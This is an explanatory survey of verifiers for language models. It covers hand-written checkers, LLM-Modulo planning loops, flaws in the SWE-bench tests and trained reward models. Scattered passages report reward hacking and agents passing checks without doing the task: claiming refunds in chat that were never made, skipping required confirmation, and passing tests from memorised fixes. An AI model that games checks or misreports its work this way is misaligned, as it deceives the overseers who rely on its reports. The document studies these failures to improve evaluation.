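# Task-Specific Verifiers and Self-Built Verification for Language Models

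## What a verifier is and how its errors are counted

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to answer requests in text. Current models also write software, prove theorems and work as agents, calling tools and changing files or databases over many steps. They make mistakes in all these tasks, and a wrong answer often reads as well as a right one. A verifier is anything that helps tell right answers from wrong ones. It takes a task and a candidate answer and returns a verdict (accept or reject) or a score.

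Many verifiers are task-specific, meaning that people prepared them for one kind of task. Examples include a program that compares answers with the key to a set of math problems and a suite of tests for a programming exercise. A task-specific verifier does not help with a task that nobody prepared for, and *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most real-world tasks are of that kind. For such a task, a model can try to construct a self-built verifier, which is one that no person wrote.

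The model that attempts the task is the solver, and each attempt is a candidate, which may be an answer, a plan, a code patch, or the whole run of an agent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a verifier as a function that maps a problem x and a candidate y to 1 or 0. An ideal verifier returns 1 exactly when y is in the set of correct solutions to x. The specification states what a candidate must satisfy to be correct. Lu and colleagues use language models to judge the candidates. A verifier that is a program or a formal tool is called a checker.

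Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use "verification" only for accepting or rejecting each candidate on its own. They call picking the best of several candidates "ranking", but note that people sometimes call rankers verifiers too. A threshold turns any score into a verdict, so errors can be counted the same way for both kinds of verifier.

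### What a verifier must know: a refund

The requirements a verifier has to check can go beyond the task text. Zhang and colleagues show this with a refund like this one. A shop's agent, which talks to customers and can change the order database, receives the task "refund the customer". Company policy also requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it issues the refund and to report the refund afterwards.

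Someone who wrote a verifier from the task text alone would probably check only for a refund in the database. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a checker for retail and airline service that works largely this way. For each task, they recorded the changes that a correct agent makes to the database. The checker accepts a run if the final database matches the one those changes produce and the agent's messages contain certain required facts. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. A run passes if its only change to the database is that return, on the right order and to the right credit card, and the agent has told the customer two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks policy by issuing the return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

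To close the gap, the verifier needs more evidence, meaning the information available to it when it judges. The database records a refund, but the customer's "yes" may appear only in the conversation, and the verifier must also establish that it came before the refund. The conversation is poor evidence of the refund itself, because an agent can write that it has returned the money without doing so. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the database for everything it can verify and the messages only for the rest. In one of their banking tasks, a checker without this rule accepted a run because the customer's date of birth appeared in the chat, although the database held no record of the required identity check.

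A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a correct one, relative to a specification. A checker that looks only for the refund can be sound for "the refund is in the database" but unsound for company policy. Soundness depends on the specification even for the strictest checkers, such as Lean, a language and program for checking mathematical proofs mechanically. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, stresses that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may not express the problem someone had in mind. Incompleteness often has simpler causes. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when its key holds "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of math answer checkers, found that the share of equivalent correct answers they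 accept differed by as much as 41 percentage points between checkers.

Task-specific and self-built verifiers differ in who supplies the missing knowledge, and when. For τ-bench, people designed the databases and policies and wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allowed only one outcome. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with a model to find ambiguities. The resulting checker is fast and cheap to run, but it covers only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A model that builds its own refund verifier starts from the task text and the database as it stood before any attempt, so it has to find the confirmation rule or guess that there is one.

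In an airline task that Zhang and colleagues examine, a coding agent wrote a checker without access to the airline's policy and needed to know how many free bags a silver member gets in basic economy. It found no bags on any basic-economy ticket in the existing bookings and guessed that the allowance was zero. The policy allows one, so the checker rejected a correct booking. Kim's blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes helpful information that a system can produce for itself, such as a critique of the candidate or tests derived from the instructions, from "privileged" information, which the system has no known way to create. The answer key to a competition problem is privileged, and a company's refund policy is closer to this second kind.

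### Three uses

A verifier can help choose among several answers. The solver generates many candidates, and the system submits one that the verifier accepts, or the one with the highest score. A verifier can also give the solver feedback, ideally with a reason ("no confirmation before the refund"), so that the solver can try again. Both uses require that failed attempts do no damage, so a refund agent would have to make its attempts on a copy of the database.

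The remaining use is in training. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a model attempts tasks, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and changes so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check of the result, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of a common version:

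1. The model produces a group of attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

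If two of eight refund attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The effects of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections depend on how the verifier is used. When a system is choosing among answers, a wrong rejection usually means one more attempt, while a wrong acceptance sends a bad answer to the customer. When the verifier is used for feedback, a wrong rejection can lead the solver to change a correct answer. In training, a wrong acceptance makes the wrong behavior more frequent, which can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well with the verifier without doing the task the verifier was meant to measure. If the refund agent is trained against the database check alone, it isn't rewarded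 for asking for confirmation.

### Error rates and what an acceptance is worth

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. A complete verifier has a TPR of 1, and a sound verifier has a TNR of 1. Discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's J, combines the two rates as TPR + TNR − 1. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that gives every candidate the same verdict, and negative when wrong candidates pass at a higher rate than correct ones. Accuracy can be high even when discrimination is zero or negative. For example, if a solver succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, a verifier that rejects everything has an accuracy of 98% and a discrimination of 0.

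None of these numbers tells a user how far to trust an answer that the verifier has accepted, because that depends on the solver as well. Let p be the solver's success rate, the share of its attempts that are correct. Of all attempts, a share p·TPR is correct and passes. A share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) is wrong and passes anyway. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

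For a verifier with a TPR of 0.7 and a TNR of 0.95, a thousand attempts come out as follows.

| Solver's success rate p | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 | 25 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 0.02 | 14 | 49 | 22% |

The verifier is the same in every row. On harder tasks, the solver produces more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so an accepted answer is less likely to be correct.

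The ratio of correct to wrong answers among those the verifier accepts is the original ratio multiplied by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 14 here. At p = 0.02, raising the TPR to 1 increases the share of accepted answers that are correct from 22% to only 29%, while raising the TNR from 0.95 to 0.99 increases it to 59%. Discrimination ranks these improvements the other way round, at 0.95 for the higher TPR and 0.69 for the higher TNR, so it is a poor guide for anyone who wants to trust accepted answers on hard tasks.

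Drawing more attempts does not solve the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N independent attempts at a task and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. Its chance of success is (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is p·TPR and s is the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts. The first factor, a/s, is the formula above, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. At p = 0.2, ten attempts succeed 67% of the time, and no number of attempts raises this above 78%. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a weak model's accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's first attempt, no amount of resampling can close the gap. They found several such models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems whose tests are not very thorough.

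Lu and colleagues subtract p from the same share to get what they call verifier gain, the most that resampling until the verifier accepts an answer can add to accuracy. The verifier in the table has a gain of 58 percentage points at p = 0.2 and 20 at p = 0.02. Across 144 pairs of solver and verifier, the correlation between predicted and actual gains became considerably stronger as the number of attempts rose from three to ten.

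TPR and TNR vary, although the arithmetic above treats them as constants. Gupta and Joshi report that the TNR of a verifier working without a reference answer fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the solver got stronger, presumably because a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to spot. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Rates measured with one solver on one set of tasks may not hold for other solvers or tasks.

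### Why checking can be easier than solving, or harder

Solving a sudoku takes a long time because one has to try many digits against many constraints. Checking a finished grid takes moments. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9, and the printed digits must still be in place. Jason Wei, in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, takes this as a model for much of AI. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

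- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict tracks real quality closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond pass and fail.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks and provide little evidence of how AI performs on them.

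Wei acknowledges that checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

A verifier can also be hard to write because it must accept every valid answer and reject the rest, whereas a solver needs only one valid answer (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *VerifierBench*). A refund agent may look up the order before or after greeting the customer, and may word its report in many ways. A verifier written with one particular run in mind will reject good runs that look different. Kim makes the point in terms of program length. Adding a search procedure turns a verifier into a solver with little extra code, but no general method turns a solver into a verifier, since a solver may never produce some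 of the correct answers. So verification can need less computation than solving and still need a fuller description of the task. Sudoku is easy to verify on both counts because its rules are short and complete.

Most work that people give to agents has no such rules. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) counts "whether code passes a specific test" among the things that are easy to verify and "whether code fulfills a specification" among the hard ones. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that the old asymmetry is reversing for coding agents, because producing a sophisticated solution has become easy and reliably verifying it is now the harder problem. Every test or rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) is a stand-in for what someone wanted, and that person often cannot state the full requirement until a bad result shows what was left out. The shop may not learn that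 "confirmation" should have included the amount until someone complains.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes checking a competition problem trivial, and good test cases do the same for many programming problems. For the refund, a person would read the policy and write the confirmation rule into the checker before the first agent runs.

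## Checkers written by people for one task

Hand-written checkers suit planning problems because many requirements on a plan, such as a budget or a fixed order of steps, can be written as short programs. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose LLM-Modulo, a general design for using such programs. It combines a large language model (LLM) with a set of external verifiers that they call critics. They argue that language models can neither plan reliably nor verify plans on their own, but are good at suggesting plans for something else to test.

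### The LLM-Modulo loop

A run goes as follows:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan. If the request is incomplete, the user first fills in the gaps with the model's help.
2. A translator, often a language model too, rewrites the plan in the form each critic needs. One critic may need a timeline and another a list of actions in a formal language.
3. The critics test the plan. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics check style and preferences, and may be language models.
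4. If the plan fails, a controller merges the critics' messages into a new prompt. A message can be a bare "try again", a list of every error, or a suggested repair.
5. The model proposes another plan. The loop ends when at least all the hard critics accept or when the budget of rounds runs out.

People help build the critics once per domain and fill in what the request leaves out once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop of prompting and checking because someone who knows the right answer can unintentionally steer a model to it through repeated prompts. The horse Clever Hans similarly seemed to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's cues.

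The loop guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies the hard critics. This guarantees the plan is correct only if each hard critic is sound, the critics together cover everything the specification requires, and their description of the world is accurate. A critic with an outdated timetable, for example, will accept a connection that no longer exists. The translator must also preserve the plan, or the critics will test a different plan from the one the user receives.

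The loop may never return an answer. It finds a solution only if the model eventually proposes one, which is what Kambhampati and colleagues mean when they write that the system's "completeness" depends on the model. The loop can also return nothing if a hard critic rejects good plans.

Results on classical planning puzzles illustrate the difference. The critic was VAL, a program that steps through a plan and checks each action against a formal model of the puzzle. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, where a plan must restack blocks into a given arrangement. It solved 70% in Logistics but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names of its actions and objects disguised. The model rarely produced a workable plan there, though any plan the loop returned had passed VAL's check.

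Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planning program can be orders of magnitude more efficient for puzzles like these. They think critics have the advantage on problems that such planners cannot express. Critics are also easier to combine than planners.

### Travel planning

In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a checker for travel itineraries. The task is to plan a trip of three, five or seven days, with transport, rooms, meals and attractions chosen from a database of about four million entries. A request can include up to five kinds of constraint: budget, room type, room rules (such as "no pets"), cuisine and means of transport. Eight more constraints apply without being stated, such as that a plan must not leave out a night's accommodation, repeat a restaurant or combine flights with driving one's own car. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a planning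 system, still uses these 13 checks, and a plan has to pass all that apply.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) turned the checks into critics and put the relevant travel data into the model's prompt. A language model converted each itinerary into JSON, a structured format that programs can read. A format critic ran first, because the other critics could not process a malformed plan. Each of the others returned pass or fail, with a message describing the problem if the plan failed. The controller added all the messages to the original prompt, and the loop ran for at most ten rounds. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) later tested newer models with the same ten-round limit. Both studies used the benchmark's 180 validation requests.

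| Model | Success with one attempt | Success with LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

The loop multiplied the success rates of the four stronger models by three to six, but every model still failed on at least three quarters of the requests.

The critics applied the same constraints as the benchmark's scoring program. Any plan that passed them all therefore counted as a success, so the studies could not show whether the critics wrongly accepted or rejected plans. A run failed only when ten rounds produced no acceptable plan. In effect, the experiment measures how well a model does when it can check its plans against the scoring program up to ten times.

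The guarantee also covers only the 13 constraints, none of which checks opening hours or whether a flight lands in time for dinner. The critics reject any plan that repeats a restaurant, even if the traveler wants to eat there twice.

Gundawar and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with only some of the critics. With the full set, the model produced 9 correct plans out of 180. It produced 5 with only the critics for unstated constraints, 3 with only those for stated constraints, and 2 with only the format critic. These counts are too small to rank the groups with confidence. But removing a critic weakens the guarantee, since the loop can then return plans that violate the constraint that critic checked.

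### What another task would need

Most of the machinery belongs to travel planning alone. People had to supply:

- a database of flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions;
- the list of constraints;
- a program to test each constraint, and a message for each kind of failure;
- a format for plans, a critic for that format, and a worked example for the prompt.

Xie and colleagues also made sure that each of their 1,225 requests had a solution by having 20 graduate students write one plan per request. Each plan took about 12 minutes, for a total of roughly 245 hours. The researchers then reviewed every request and plan themselves.

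A different task could use the same loop and controller, but most of the rest would have to change. The later study by Gundawar and colleagues shows this even for closely related tasks. For trips through several cities, they used critics that checked the length of each stay, the availability of flights, and whether the traveler was in the right city for each event. For calendar scheduling, they used a critic that looked for clashes between appointments. With GPT-4o, success rose from 3.4% to 40.0% on trips and from 56.1% to 83.3% on calendars.

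In a third task, the model had to plan a day to meet as many friends as possible. The critic checked that each friend was available and that the traveler would be in the right place. As described, it did not check the number of meetings, so a feasible plan with only one would pass. GPT-4o improved less on this task, from 49.1% to 59.8%.

Some of the rewriting can be automated. The code GPT-4-Turbo wrote for several of the travel critics needed only minor corrections, but Gundawar and colleagues had told the model what each critic should test and which data it could use.

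*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for household robots that is easier to adapt and consists of about 250 lines of rules. For example, a robot can pick up an object only if it has found one and its hand is empty, and it can put something into a container only if the container is open. To adapt the checker to a new set of actions, someone lists what each action requires and what it changes. The researchers also recovered most of the rules automatically from records of which actions had succeeded and which had failed.

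The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. When it screened actions before execution, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by up to 11 percentage points. But these rules establish only that each step is possible, and checking whether the robot had finished its task was much harder. One automatic goal checker scored the reference plans at 8%, although the simulator had accepted their steps. Bui and colleagues concluded that their goal checkers were unreliable and had two people rate a sample of 72 results instead.

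### A sound checker compared with self-critique

LLM-Modulo keeps hard criticism away from the model that proposes the plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether that separation matters. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and three kinds of problem for which a program can settle every answer:

- In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A mathematics library evaluates the result.
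- In graph coloring, the solver colors the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. A short loop checks every connection.
- In STRIPS planning, the solver finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, given a formal statement of what each action requires and changes. The researchers used Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, with VAL as the checker.

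For self-critique, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it judged the answer wrong, the next prompt included all the attempts and critiques so far. This continued for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, the sound checker judged the answers instead and gave one of three kinds of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or all the errors. The researchers also tried giving no feedback, sending the original prompt repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

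The table shows the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 in each domain.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checker, same prompt, up to 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
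| Checker, same prompt, up to 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the success rate everywhere except in Blocksworld, where it helped less than any form of checking by VAL. Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's errors as a judge, and their counts give the following rates.

| Domain | TPR | TNR | Discrimination |
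|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 89.6% | 0.69 |
| Graph coloring | 4.2% | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 81.4% | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 99.5% | 0.02 |

In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. A loop that uses such a judge discards correct answers and continues until time runs out, often ending with a worse answer. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's verdicts were 79.6% accurate even though it rejected nearly everything.

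The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. If the measured error rates had held in the loop, 15 independent attempts should have raised success from 5% to about 25%, by the formula for repeated attempts given earlier, but self-critique ended at 3%. One likely reason is that the error rates were measured on a broad range of puzzles, while the loop ran on a hundred of the harder ones. The attempts also were not independent, since each prompt included the earlier critiques. Stechly and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's critiques were wrong, and these errors may have led it away from good answers.

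Asking the model again after a rejection, without feedback, kept most of the gain. With 25 attempts, this beat every kind of feedback in every domain but Blocksworld. It had ten more attempts than the feedback methods, but the extra attempts take little compute because the prompt does not grow with each failure. The gain also depended on the checker. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without checking any, did about as well as a single attempt.

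In Blocksworld, telling GPT-4 the first error raised its success from 60% to 87%, well above what repetition achieved. This result fits poorly with Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of feedback matters much less than earlier work suggested. An error message from VAL identifies the action that failed and the condition it needed, which may be more useful for fixing an answer than learning that an expression equals 12 instead of 24.

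Later models give different results from GPT-4 when they judge their own answers. The benefit of a sound checker doesn't depend on the model's skill as a judge, although a better solver will need fewer attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues more generally that models should supply guesses and external verifiers should certify them.

### The cost and defects of human-written tests

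Software requirements are rarely as simple as the rule for graph coloring, and SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, uses tests written by people as a substitute for them. Its tasks come from problem reports, called issues, in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch. The checker runs the tests that came with the developers' fix, along with tests of existing features that should still work. The developers wrote the tests for their fix to confirm that one change, but the benchmark also uses them to judge patches that solve the problem in other ways.

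To review these tests for OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people labeling each one. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task.

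Some of the tests were almost impossible to pass fairly. One issue reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". The tests required a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a later discussion. The agent could not see the tests or the discussion.

OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best openly available agent software, up from 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

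Some tests still accepted wrong patches, and others still rejected correct ones. Zhang and colleagues recount that a year later, 26 of the 500 tasks were found to have tests that accepted wrong patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was seriously flawed.

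In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation. For example, the tests for a change to the pylint project import a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features the description left out. One task from the sympy project described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

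Models can also pass such tests from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning referred to a parameter that appears in the project's release notes but not in the task. When a test requires an arbitrary name, a model that saw the original fix in training can pass, while another model fails with an equally good patch.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models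 had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be due to tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Official checkers for other agent benchmarks also make mistakes, more often by accepting wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these checkers on deliberately wrong candidates, such as ones missing one required step. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the checkers for 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks accepted at least one such candidate. For 23 other tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks because the correct outcome was an unchanged database and the checker checked only the database.

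The strongest checkers in that audit belonged to DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose creators wrote the tests by hand to accept any patch that provides the requested feature. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks.

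## Verifiers trained on labelled answers

A hand-written checker requires someone to state what a correct answer must satisfy. For a legal argument or a laboratory protocol, people often find it easier to judge a given answer than to write down the rule. They can instead build a trained verifier by collecting many answers, labelling each one right or wrong, and training a model to predict the label. Researchers call the result a reward model because its score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training one often requires hundreds of thousands of labels.

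### Scoring the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They used versions of GPT-3 and a new set of grade-school math problems, GSM8K, with 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing.

1. Train a solver briefly on the training problems and their worked solutions. Longer training makes its attempts too similar to one another.
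2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each by comparing its final answer with the key. This gives about 750,000 labeled solutions.
3. Train a separate model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and submit the one with the highest score.

The verifier gives a score after every token, which is a word or piece of a word. If v_t is the score after token t, T is the number of tokens, and the label y is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes

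(1/T)·Σ (v_t − y)² + the usual loss for predicting the next token.

The second term keeps training the verifier on the language of solutions. Later verifiers of this type, known as outcome reward models, usually give one score s to the whole solution and are trained to minimize the cross-entropy, −[y·log s + (1 − y)·log(1 − s)]. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

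A solver of 6 billion parameters with a verifier did slightly better than one of 175 billion without. This was striking in 2021, but current models solve such problems without help, and the weaknesses that Cobbe and colleagues found are of more lasting interest. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorized the right answers before it learned anything general about good reasoning. A small verifier with a large solver also worked better than a large verifier with a small solver, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on coarse cues.

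The success rate of the 6-billion-parameter system rose as it drew more candidates per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores very highly, and the system submits whichever solution scores highest.

### Scoring each step

A solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning also matches the answer key, so it is labelled correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) addressed this by having people label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. A verifier trained on such labels is called a process reward model. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. To get more from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that their current verifier rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. In a simulation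 with smaller models, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

Labeling stopped at the first wrong step. If T′ is the number of that step (or of the last step, if all are right), z_t is the label of step t and s_t its score, the standard loss averages the cross-entropy over the labeled steps:

(1/T′)·Σ −[z_t·log s_t + (1 − z_t)·log(1 − s_t)], for t from 1 to T′.

Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying their step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is right. For example, a solution with ten steps scored 0.98 each gets 0.82. Many later systems use the lowest step score instead.

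The verifier was a version of GPT-4 trained on step labels. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. This was well ahead of both an outcome verifier and a majority vote, which submits the most common answer. The two verifiers had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a controlled experiment with smaller models, training on step labels still gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data. The large verifier supplied the labels in that experiment because human labelling would have cost too much.

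### Writing a critique before the verdict

Both kinds of verifier so far return only numbers. A generative verifier first writes a critique of the solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, describe how to train one. An existing model writes critiques of labeled solutions, and the makers keep those whose verdict agrees with the label. The verifier then learns to reproduce the critiques that remain. For a critique of L tokens v_1 to v_L about a problem and solution x, the loss is

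(1/L)·Σ −log P(v_i | x, v_1 … v_(i−1)).

When it judges a new solution, the verifier writes several critiques. The score is the average, over those critiques, of

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to the two words at the end. Nobody has to write a critique by hand, but the labels are still necessary, because they determine which critiques go into the training data. The method is also slow. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a generative verifier took 0.057 seconds per solution and one that returned only a score took 0.0005.

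### Mathematics verifiers in other fields

OpenAI described the methods of the 2021 work as "relatively domain agnostic". That is true of the training method, which needs only answers and labels, but the finished verifier depends much more on the field its labels came from.

Lightman and colleagues ran an early test on recent school exams. Their step verifier picked the right answer to 80.0% of AP Chemistry questions, compared with 71.7% for a majority vote, and to 86.7% of AP Physics questions, compared with 82.2%. The gains amount to five questions out of 60 in chemistry and two out of 45 in physics. Both subjects involve a lot of calculation. The outcome verifier did worse than the majority vote in both.

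Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *VersaPRM*. They took up to 150 questions per field from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions, and used a small Llama model to generate 16 solutions per question. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by its lowest step score. The table compares Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the mathematics verifier that did best on mathematics, with VersaPRM, which they trained on many fields. Gains are in percentage points over an unweighted majority vote.

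| Field | Majority vote | Gain with mathematics verifier | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Business | 61.3% | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0% | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4% | +0.1 | +2.1 |
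| Psychology | 61.6% | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +4.3 |

The mathematics verifier's gain in law is about half a question. Four other mathematics verifiers did little better there, with a best gain of 1.3 points. VersaPRM's gain is 11 or 12 questions in law but only about two in history.

VersaPRM began as a mathematics verifier trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels. Zeng and colleagues then trained it on 84,098 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions. A larger Llama model labeled these solutions by looking for the first bad step. Its prompt included the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution was correct and 70% of the verdicts that it contained an error. Without the answer and definitions in the prompt,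 agreement on the solutions originally judged correct fell to 7%. The labels therefore probably depend heavily on an answer key, which a new task usually lacks.

The test questions came from the same benchmark and fields as the training questions. VersaPRM's results therefore show that labels from law help with law questions, but provide little evidence about fields without labels. Familiarity with the question format does not explain the whole gain, because a verifier trained on mixed fields beat one trained on the same number of MMLU-Pro mathematics questions.

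*ContextPRM* (2025) aims to train a verifier that transfers better across fields. It relabels each step in VersaPRM's training solutions by whether the step follows soundly from the one before. Across nine fields remote from mathematics, the new verifier gained 6.5 points over a majority vote, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. It still beat VersaPRM when trained on a single non-mathematical field, so some of what it learned seems to carry over. It did slightly worse than VersaPRM in mathematics.

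The relabeling also found an error in a quarter of the solutions that the old labels had marked entirely correct. Either many of the old labels were wrong or the two standards measure different things. A verifier trained on either set of labels will learn that set's standard.

### Which kind of verifier travels best

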